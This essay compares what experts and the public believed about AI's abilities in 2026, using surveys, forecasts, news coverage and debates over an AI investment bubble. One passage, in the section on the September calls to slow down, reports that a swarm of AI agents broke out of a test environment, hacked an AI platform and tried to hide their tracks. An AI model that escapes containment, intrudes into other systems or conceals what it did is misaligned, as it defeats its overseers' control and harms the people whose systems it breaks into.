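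In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The typical expert said 3.4 hours and the typical member of the public said 3 hours. But their forecasts of when AI would reach eight hours differed by seven years.

Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two answers imply that the length of task AI can handle would take more than seven years to double. The experts' answers imply about three years. METR's latest estimate, for tasks that AI completes half the time, is a doubling every 3.6 months. Both groups expected progress to slow enormously, and the public expected it to nearly stop. Before the survey closed, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, already more than the public had forecast for December.

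The researchers finished all these surveys before July 2026, so the answers can't show how the public reacted to the proofs of that autumn.

### Where specialists disagree and the public expects more

Experts disagreed with one another about the Millennium Problems much more than they disagreed with the public. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the most pessimistic quarter gave it about 10% or less. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the female experts.

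Some specialists' knowledge of AI also goes out of date. In June 2026 the University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'* (2026) stated that a language model is "unreliable at complex mathematics" and has to pass hard equations to conventional software. Less than four weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by reasoning in words. The warning was good advice a few years earlier, and may still have been right about a cheap model doing arithmetic.

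On some questions the public expects more of AI than specialists do. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts. The public was also more likely to predict job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. The main exception was truck drivers, with 62% of experts expecting fewer of those jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The experts may have been thinking of self-driving vehicles, which most Americans had never ridden in.

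In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults whether AI systems can have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. In May 2024, the typical member of the public gave a 5% chance that some system already had such experiences, and the typical researcher gave 1%. The two groups made similar forecasts for later in the century.

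The same survey suggests one reason why people who agree about whether machines have feelings might still disagree about what machines can do. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers didn't think so for any of the tasks listed. Someone who believes that writing a good book requires feelings, and that machines have none, would conclude that a machine can't write one. A specialist who doesn't think writing requires feelings can agree that machines have none and still expect a machine to write a good book.

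*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a similar difference over creativity. In a survey of 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI systems, 74% of the public strongly denied that AI could be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited both groups through mailing lists and social media, so the exact percentages aren't reliable estimates for the wider populations. They suggest that practitioners may call a system creative if it produces new ideas, whether or not it means anything by them. If so, two people could agree on what Claude contributed to the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether Claude was creative.

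### Old, free and unused models

Many specialists suspect that the public is judging AI by worse systems than specialists use. About half of American adults used no chatbot in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and 24% used one daily. ChatGPT had been used by 44% of adults and Claude by 6%. More people (60%) had read the AI summaries above search results. Search companies have to produce those summaries quickly and free of charge, so they are unlikely to use their strongest models.

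Baker's reporting suggests that most people use cheap or free chatbots, though Pew didn't ask who paid, whereas most of the MIT mathematicians who use AI for research pay for it. How recently someone used a chatbot also matters. At the pace METR measured, a person who tried one in November 2025, was disappointed and never went back would be judging AI by a system that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as a current one can.

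In October 2026 ABC News Australia published Masoud Kamgarpour's account of a mathematician who thought AI was hype until he paid for a current model. It is a good illustration but only one case, and people who change their minds are more likely to have a story worth publishing than people who pay for a month, remain unimpressed and cancel.

Access can't be the whole explanation. The experts on the forecasting panel presumably knew the current models much better than the public did, yet they were no better at foreseeing the solution of a Millennium Problem. A subscription also wouldn't have revealed everything, because Anthropic obtained its August result on the zeta function with a research version of Claude that outsiders could judge only by what it had produced.

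Greater use doesn't make people like AI, either. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society. The access explanation predicts only that younger people should think AI is more capable. Researchers could test that explanation by taking a group of occasional users, giving a random half of them a month's subscription to a leading model, then asking the whole group what AI will be able to do in a year.

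### Errors in everyday use

People who use AI every day often see it make mistakes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and it gets 97% of them right. She will get about two wrong answers a week, or more than 100 a year. In that year she might also read about a dozen famous AI-written proofs, none of which affects her life. She could reasonably think that AI often gets things wrong.

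Visible mistakes can also put people off a system that is better than the alternative. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it err, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the person. The model was much simpler than a modern chatbot, but chatbot users also see the system make mistakes.

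Specialists worry about AI's errors about as much as the public does. In Pew's 2024 survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Most users don't seem to regard their own experience as bad. By February 2026, 30% of all American adults said that chatbots made them more productive, and 5% said the opposite. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so those figures amount to about 60% and 10% of users.

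So everyday errors probably explain less of the gap in attitudes than one might expect, but they do explain some arguments in which both people are right. If a user says that AI can't do mathematics because it got her mortgage payments wrong, and a specialist replies that it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, the user is talking about reliability and the specialist about capability.

### Judging a proof by who made it

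Hardly anyone can follow a proof about the zeta function, and most mathematicians can't judge a proof far outside their own field. Everyone else has to decide whom to believe, as people do with most of science, and this usually works. But the first news of an AI-written proof often comes from the company that built the system, and about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in AI companies to act responsibly. The false refutation of the Riemann proof reached a large audience, most of whom couldn't check it but could easily have had an opinion of Anthropic.

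People may also think less of a piece of work simply because they believe an AI made it. In an experiment cited by Loakman and Lin, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. People liked the paintings more when they were labelled as human work, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 participants. Participants rated the writing about 6% lower on average when told that AI had been involved. A penalty of that size could decide a close contest between two stories, but it is much too small to explain why someone would dismiss a famous proof.

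None of these experiments used mathematics. The closest to science is a 2024 study by Moritz Reis and colleagues, who gave 2,280 people the same medical advice, attributed to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. The label therefore affects judgements of factual advice as well as of art.

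An AI label may affect judgements of proofs less, because who wrote a proof has no bearing on whether its steps follow. The meaning of a painting can depend on who painted it and why, so a viewer who values an AI's picture less isn't necessarily making a mistake. Researchers could test whether mathematicians mark down AI proofs by showing them the same short argument, telling half of them that an AI wrote it, and asking separately whether it is correct and how much they admire it. The painting experiment suggests that the label would lower their admiration. They would clearly be making a mistake if it also changed their judgement of whether the proof is correct.

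### Careers and money

The forecasting panel provides little evidence that specialists rate AI highly because their salaries depend on it. If that were the reason, people who work in the AI industry should predict faster progress than other experts. The panel includes 76 people from the industry, as well as computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. *Introducing LEAP* compared each kind of expert with the others on every question about progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

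That is good evidence that money doesn't have a large effect on forecasts, but only 20 of the 76 worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to detect a small effect. The heads of those companies made much bolder predictions than the panel. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Company heads have the most to gain from such statements, but they also see new models before anyone else, and the panel's forecasts can't show which of these explains the bolder predictions.

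Mathematicians have the opposite incentive. If AI can do their work, their skills lose some of their value, so self-interest should make them play down what it can do. Many have instead acknowledged its ability. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal stated that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in a declaration that also criticises the AI companies (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that in the same month 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". These criticisms and warnings do not help the companies' reputations, so the medallists' statement about ability is more believable than the same words in a press release.

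People can also acquire a financial stake in AI after they are convinced of its abilities. In Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*, the mathematician Ken Ono describes becoming depressed one summer because his "bread and butter" seemed to be a few keystrokes away for a model that had read all his papers. He joined the AI industry only later, so his job was not what first convinced him. If many specialists followed the same path, people in the industry would think highly of AI even if their pay had no effect on their judgement.

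Specialists' careers seem to have more influence on what they think is acceptable. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without permission, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may benefit from faster development, while other people's jobs are under threat. Among the experts in Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

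### Failures and marvels in the news

News coverage could lead readers to underestimate or overestimate AI. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) appeared on 31 August 2026 under a summary that described language models as "getting better at solving some puzzles". AI had already found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by then, but someone who saw only the summary would have had little idea that anything extraordinary had happened. Ten days later, Scientific American introduced *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) by asking what happens "when machines surpass the most brilliant human minds", and someone who saw only that introduction might have thought mathematicians were already redundant.

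Stories about failure spread easily too. The claim that 95% of company AI pilots bring no return made headlines despite weak evidence. It helped that the claim was short and about money, whereas a reader needs several paragraphs of background to see why a result about the zeta function matters.

A headline shows what an editor chose to print, but readers may ignore it or already agree with it. People who already distrust AI may also seek out stories about its failures. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, only about eight analysed news coverage, while about 31 were survey experiments. An experiment could test the effect of coverage by giving randomly chosen readers a story about either an AI-written proof or a chatbot's blunder, then asking them a month later what they thought AI could do.

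## How beliefs about the bubble and beliefs about capability affect each other

People who think AI is a bubble often think its abilities are overstated too, but plenty of people hold one belief without the other. Three of the four possible combinations have well-known holders:

| | AI investment is a bubble | AI investment is not a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very capable | Jeff Bezos | Jensen Huang |
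| AI's abilities are overstated | Michael Burry | Nobody prominent |

When Bezos called the boom an industrial bubble in October 2025, he also predicted that AI would change every industry. A month later Huang, who then ran Nvidia, told investors that he saw "something very different" from a bubble. By July 2026 Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, was betting against AI-related shares and had begun to criticise the technology as well as their price, according to the Miami Herald (2026). In September he argued that large language models are not artificial general intelligence, so there is no AI that needs slowing down, according to the Chinese news report *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏？* (JRJ, 2026).

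No prominent commentator seems to think that AI is weak but the investment is sound, though the position is coherent. If Doctorow is right that companies with little competition will buy AI that does a job badly, AI companies could make good profits from poor products, although he expects a crash himself.

Many ordinary people may hold something close to this view. Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026) reports a survey from the turn of the year about what would happen in 2026. Six weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI. The two percentages add up to 132%, so if both polls are accurate, at least 32% of Americans distrusted AI and expected the boom to continue. Both questions are imperfect measures of this view, because people can distrust a system they consider very capable, and someone who sees a bubble may expect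 it to last another year.

### How far one belief should affect the other

Someone's opinion of AI's abilities should somewhat affect her opinion of investment in AI, because weak products are harder to sell. Suppose she thinks investors have a 90% chance of losing money if AI's abilities are overstated, and a 60% chance if they aren't. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the abilities are overstated, she should put the overall chance of losses at 66%. A friend who puts the chance of overstatement at 80%, and agrees with her about everything else, should put the chance of losses at 84%. Their estimates of the chance of overstatement differ by 60 percentage points, but their estimates of the chance of losses differ by only 18.

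Heavy losses can also be a reason to doubt what a company says about its systems, because a company that needs new investors every few months is under more pressure to exaggerate. Outsiders should be warier of its claims about unreleased models or satisfied customers. That pressure matters very little when judging a proof that people outside the company have checked.

A bubble could make AI more capable. If investors pay for more computing power than future profits justify, companies can use some of it on problems with no commercial value. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used perhaps $15 million of computing, which a company under pressure to make a profit might have refused to pay for. So people who believe investors are overspending should, if anything, expect more famous proofs while the spending continues.

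### "It is a bubble, so the proof is hype"

In autumn 2025 the literary magazine N+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's "dizzying pace of improvement" would stall. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans quotes the prediction in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* and points out that three much better models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, came out within weeks. A crash could slow that improvement by cutting off money for training. But N+1 also wrote that improvement was already slowing with GPT-5, which nobody can establish from the state of the market.

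Defector's line about the Riemann announcement, "That doesn't mean anything. It could have been pre-IPO", is part of a parody of Camus. Read alone, it seems to make the same mistake by suggesting that a company with shares to sell would announce anything. But the essay goes on to accept that Alpöge's result "did what it said on the tin", and its author fears that the present era of mathematics is ending, which someone who thought the proof was hype would have no reason to fear.

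Taken literally, the remark is half right. The timeline Mowshowitz reports from Alpöge's letter dates the full result to 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but Alpöge announced it the day after trading began. A determined critic could have found a financial motive for any date, so the timing does not support the accusation.

Singal, who has defended the proof, says he has no idea whether AI is a bubble and doesn't think the answer matters much to what AI can do. He points out that the internet kept changing people's lives after Pets.com collapsed.

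### "The proof is real, so there is no bubble"

Clear examples of the opposite mistake are harder to find. The closest one is older than the proofs. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* quotes a writer who complains that people keep saying "it's all a big bubble about to pop" and are "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while others raise the ceiling. The writer answers a claim about prices with a claim about abilities, but may only have meant that talk of a bubble distracts people from the progress.

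Kagan-Kans argues in the other direction, from the money to the technology. He asks how "spicy autocomplete", Doctorow's phrase for AI, could account for the trillions of dollars that investors have put into it. He also notes that AI companies' revenue has been growing five- to tenfold a year. The revenue is decent evidence that customers find the systems useful, but the investment is much weaker evidence, because investors also paid for a vast amount of fibre-optic cable that almost nobody was using in 2001. Kagan-Kans still says a crash is entirely possible, though he adds that it probably wouldn't stop AI development.

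### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Some people took this as an excuse for disappointing finances. Burry called it self-serving, arguing that a slowdown would hold back fast-moving rivals and that talk of danger would keep investors excited before the companies listed their shares. JRJ reported his remarks under a headline that described the calls as hype concealing slowing growth.

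A slowdown could improve a company's accounts. According to iNews24's *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (2026), a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, companies would save on training while the models they already sell kept bringing in money. For example, a company with $40 billion of revenue that spends $20 billion running its models and $25 billion training new ones loses $5 billion a year. If it halves its training budget, it makes $7.5 billion. The profit lasts only until a rival releases something better, so the company would want its rivals to slow down too.

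OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this reading. The company said it was postponing its share listing until 2027 for safety reasons, but The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation.

Anthropic's behaviour fits less well. The company went ahead with its listing at a price that assumed years of very fast growth, which a slowdown would have put at risk. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that it also committed to independent evaluators, which does nothing to hide a revenue shortfall.

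There were other reasons to speak up that month. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee's public resignation over safety, which alarmed people who rarely talked about AI. A company could have wanted to slow down because of these events and also welcomed the savings.

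Burry's claim that there is no AI to slow down is about the technology, so the companies' motives don't support it. He made it about a week after an OpenAI model solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem. He may be right that language models fall short of general intelligence, but governments regulate many technologies that aren't intelligent.

Burry's opponents could also question his motives, since he makes money when AI shares fall. By October he was openly hoping for a crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing, according to TechSpot's *“The Big Short” investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). Huang, whose company sold the chips, argued against any slowdown and urged the industry to "run as fast as you can". Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would exclude all these people from the debate without showing whether a slowdown was wise.

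### Feelings, identity and taking sides

Psychologists have found that a general like or dislike of a technology can affect several judgements about it at once. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to explain why people who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial. In reality, risky technologies tend to have large benefits, because people ban or abandon those that are dangerous and useless. The researchers suggested that people derive both ratings from an overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

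In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants. Half had about five seconds for each answer, and the others had no time limit. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it, where −1 would mean that one rating always falls as the other rises. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it.

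In their second experiment, American students read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. After reading a text that argued nuclear power was safe but didn't mention its benefits, students lowered their average rating of its risks from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, the intended rating changed in only half of cases. When it did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

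*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) found the same strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two larger studies, but reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it was riskier.

The affect heuristic could explain why someone who dislikes AI companies thinks both that their shares will crash and that their products are useless. But a system can be capable without being useful, and people can dislike AI because they think it is very capable. Nobody appears to have tested the link directly by giving people bad news about AI companies' finances and then asking them what the systems can do.

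People may also resist evidence that would put them at odds with their own side. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective reasoning. In an experiment that he and his colleagues first reported in 2013, 1,111 Americans looked at a small table of results. In one version it was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

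Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Someone who looks only at the 223 users who got better could wrongly conclude that the cream works. Participants who were good with numbers interpreted the figures correctly more often. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones did.

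That last finding has not held up well. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, following a plan published in advance, they found no good evidence that numerical skill makes the bias worse. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object more basically that such experiments can't easily distinguish protecting an identity from ordinary reasoning. A person with good grounds to expect one result may sensibly be suspicious of data that point the other way. For example, someone who remembered OpenAI's false Erdős announcement had reasonable cause to doubt the Riemann proof for a day, whatever their politics.

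A financial stake can bias people in the same way. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real lawsuit and randomly assigned one to represent the injured person and the other the defendant. Both could earn money by accurately guessing the judge's award. Those on the injured person's side still guessed a higher award, but the gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the file. Investors who buy AI shares, or bet against them, before reading about AI are in the same position as the people who knew their side before reading the file.

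### What polls show about the two beliefs together

No published poll seems to report how beliefs about the bubble and beliefs about capability are related. YouGov came close in February 2026, when it found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI and 54% thought companies were investing too much in it. However, YouGov did not report how many people gave both answers. The overlap could be anywhere from 12% to 54% of Americans, so the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.9.

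A survey of 100 chief executives by the accounting firm KPMG has the same limitation. Wilkins's *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble* reports that a quarter believed there was an AI spending bubble and 80% planned to spend on AI anyway, so at least five must have given both answers. An executive can think that investors are overpaying for AI companies and still want to use what those companies sell, though Wilkins sees the two answers as contradictory.

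The idea that one belief drives the other therefore rests on examples, and commentators tend to choose examples that make their opponents look bad.

### Left-wing scepticism and its critics

Many of those examples come from *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026), in which Kagan-Kans accuses intellectuals on the American left of treating AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all describing language models as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. He traces the idea to Emily Bender, and says that people who repeat it think they are describing what AI can do when they have really adopted a philosophical position about meaning. He argues that because they consider the technology fake, they have to explain the investment as a con.

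Singal made a similar appeal in March in an essay calling for better left-wing critics of AI, then wrote a second piece answering objections. He says he has since become less sympathetic to the sceptics, mainly because Claude has improved so much.

Other writers had already answered this kind of criticism. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI sceptics into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and bad. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about both who the sceptics were and what they believed. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, concedes that the hostility is sometimes overstated but attributes it to "a well-earned distrust" of the industry. Kagan-Kans partly agrees, quoting the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who doesn't share the autocomplete view but thinks the industry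 lost credibility by spending a decade promoting cryptocurrencies.

In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, a progressive, largely agrees with Kagan-Kans about the political danger and says that her side needs "to get our story straight". But the evidence for a general left-wing failure is thin, because quotations from four magazines don't show what their readers believe. Some prominent people on the left take AI's power very seriously. Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Phillips also criticises the idea that alarm about AI is "criti-hype" which only helps the big technology companies. Merchant, a critic of those companies, rejects the claim that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against the companies.

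Distrust of AI is also found on the right. YouGov found that only a minority in each party trusted AI, though Republicans were more likely to trust it than Democrats or independents were. Some on the right also dismiss arguments because of who might profit from them. In September David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said, much as Burry did, that nobody should pretend the companies' reasons for wanting a slowdown were altruistic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks that portrayed warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders with their own interests helped spread the attacks.

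Enthusiasts can be as emotionally invested in AI as its critics. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". This may be true of some people, but it can't show that their predictions are wrong. Kagan-Kans offers a less insulting explanation of why the two sides came to disagree. Researchers who expected fast progress tended to leave universities for AI companies, which had the computing power they needed, so the academics who stayed were on average more doubtful. He thinks this has probably made the industry too optimistic and universities too sceptical. People who trust only one of these groups therefore hear a biased sample of expert opinion.

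### What each mistake costs

People who infer from a bubble that AI can't do much may see no need to prepare for it. Kagan-Kans makes this complaint about N+1, since anyone who expects the technology to stall soon by itself would see nothing to regulate. A writer quoted in *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous* warns that people who call AI useless risk letting OpenAI "make Microsoft, AT&T and Standard Oil look like lemonade stands". The risk would be greatest just after a crash, when legislators might drop safety rules because AI seemed to have failed, even though the models still worked and anyone could download many of them.

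The same mistake can cost investors money by leading them to keep shares in companies that AI is about to replace, or to bet against AI shares too early. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, had risen by almost 700% before Burry disclosed his bet against them in July. Anyone who had made the same bet when the shares had only doubled would by then have lost about three times what they had sold the shares for, and might have had to close the bet before any fall came.

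People who infer from the proofs that there is no bubble risk paying far too much for good companies, as buyers of Microsoft and Cisco shares did in 2000. Governments that make the same mistake can put other people's money at risk. Suppose an electricity company borrows $1 billion to build a power station for a data centre, and plans to recover the cost evenly over 25 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the company has yet to recover $800 million. Even if the AI that ran there had proved the Riemann hypothesis, local households may have to pay the rest through their bills unless another large customer appears.

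Officials can guard against both mistakes without first agreeing on how good AI is. A bank regulator should check whether lenders would survive a 60% fall in AI shares, however good the models are. A safety agency should test whether a new model can break into a hospital's computers, even if the company that made it is about to go bankrupt.
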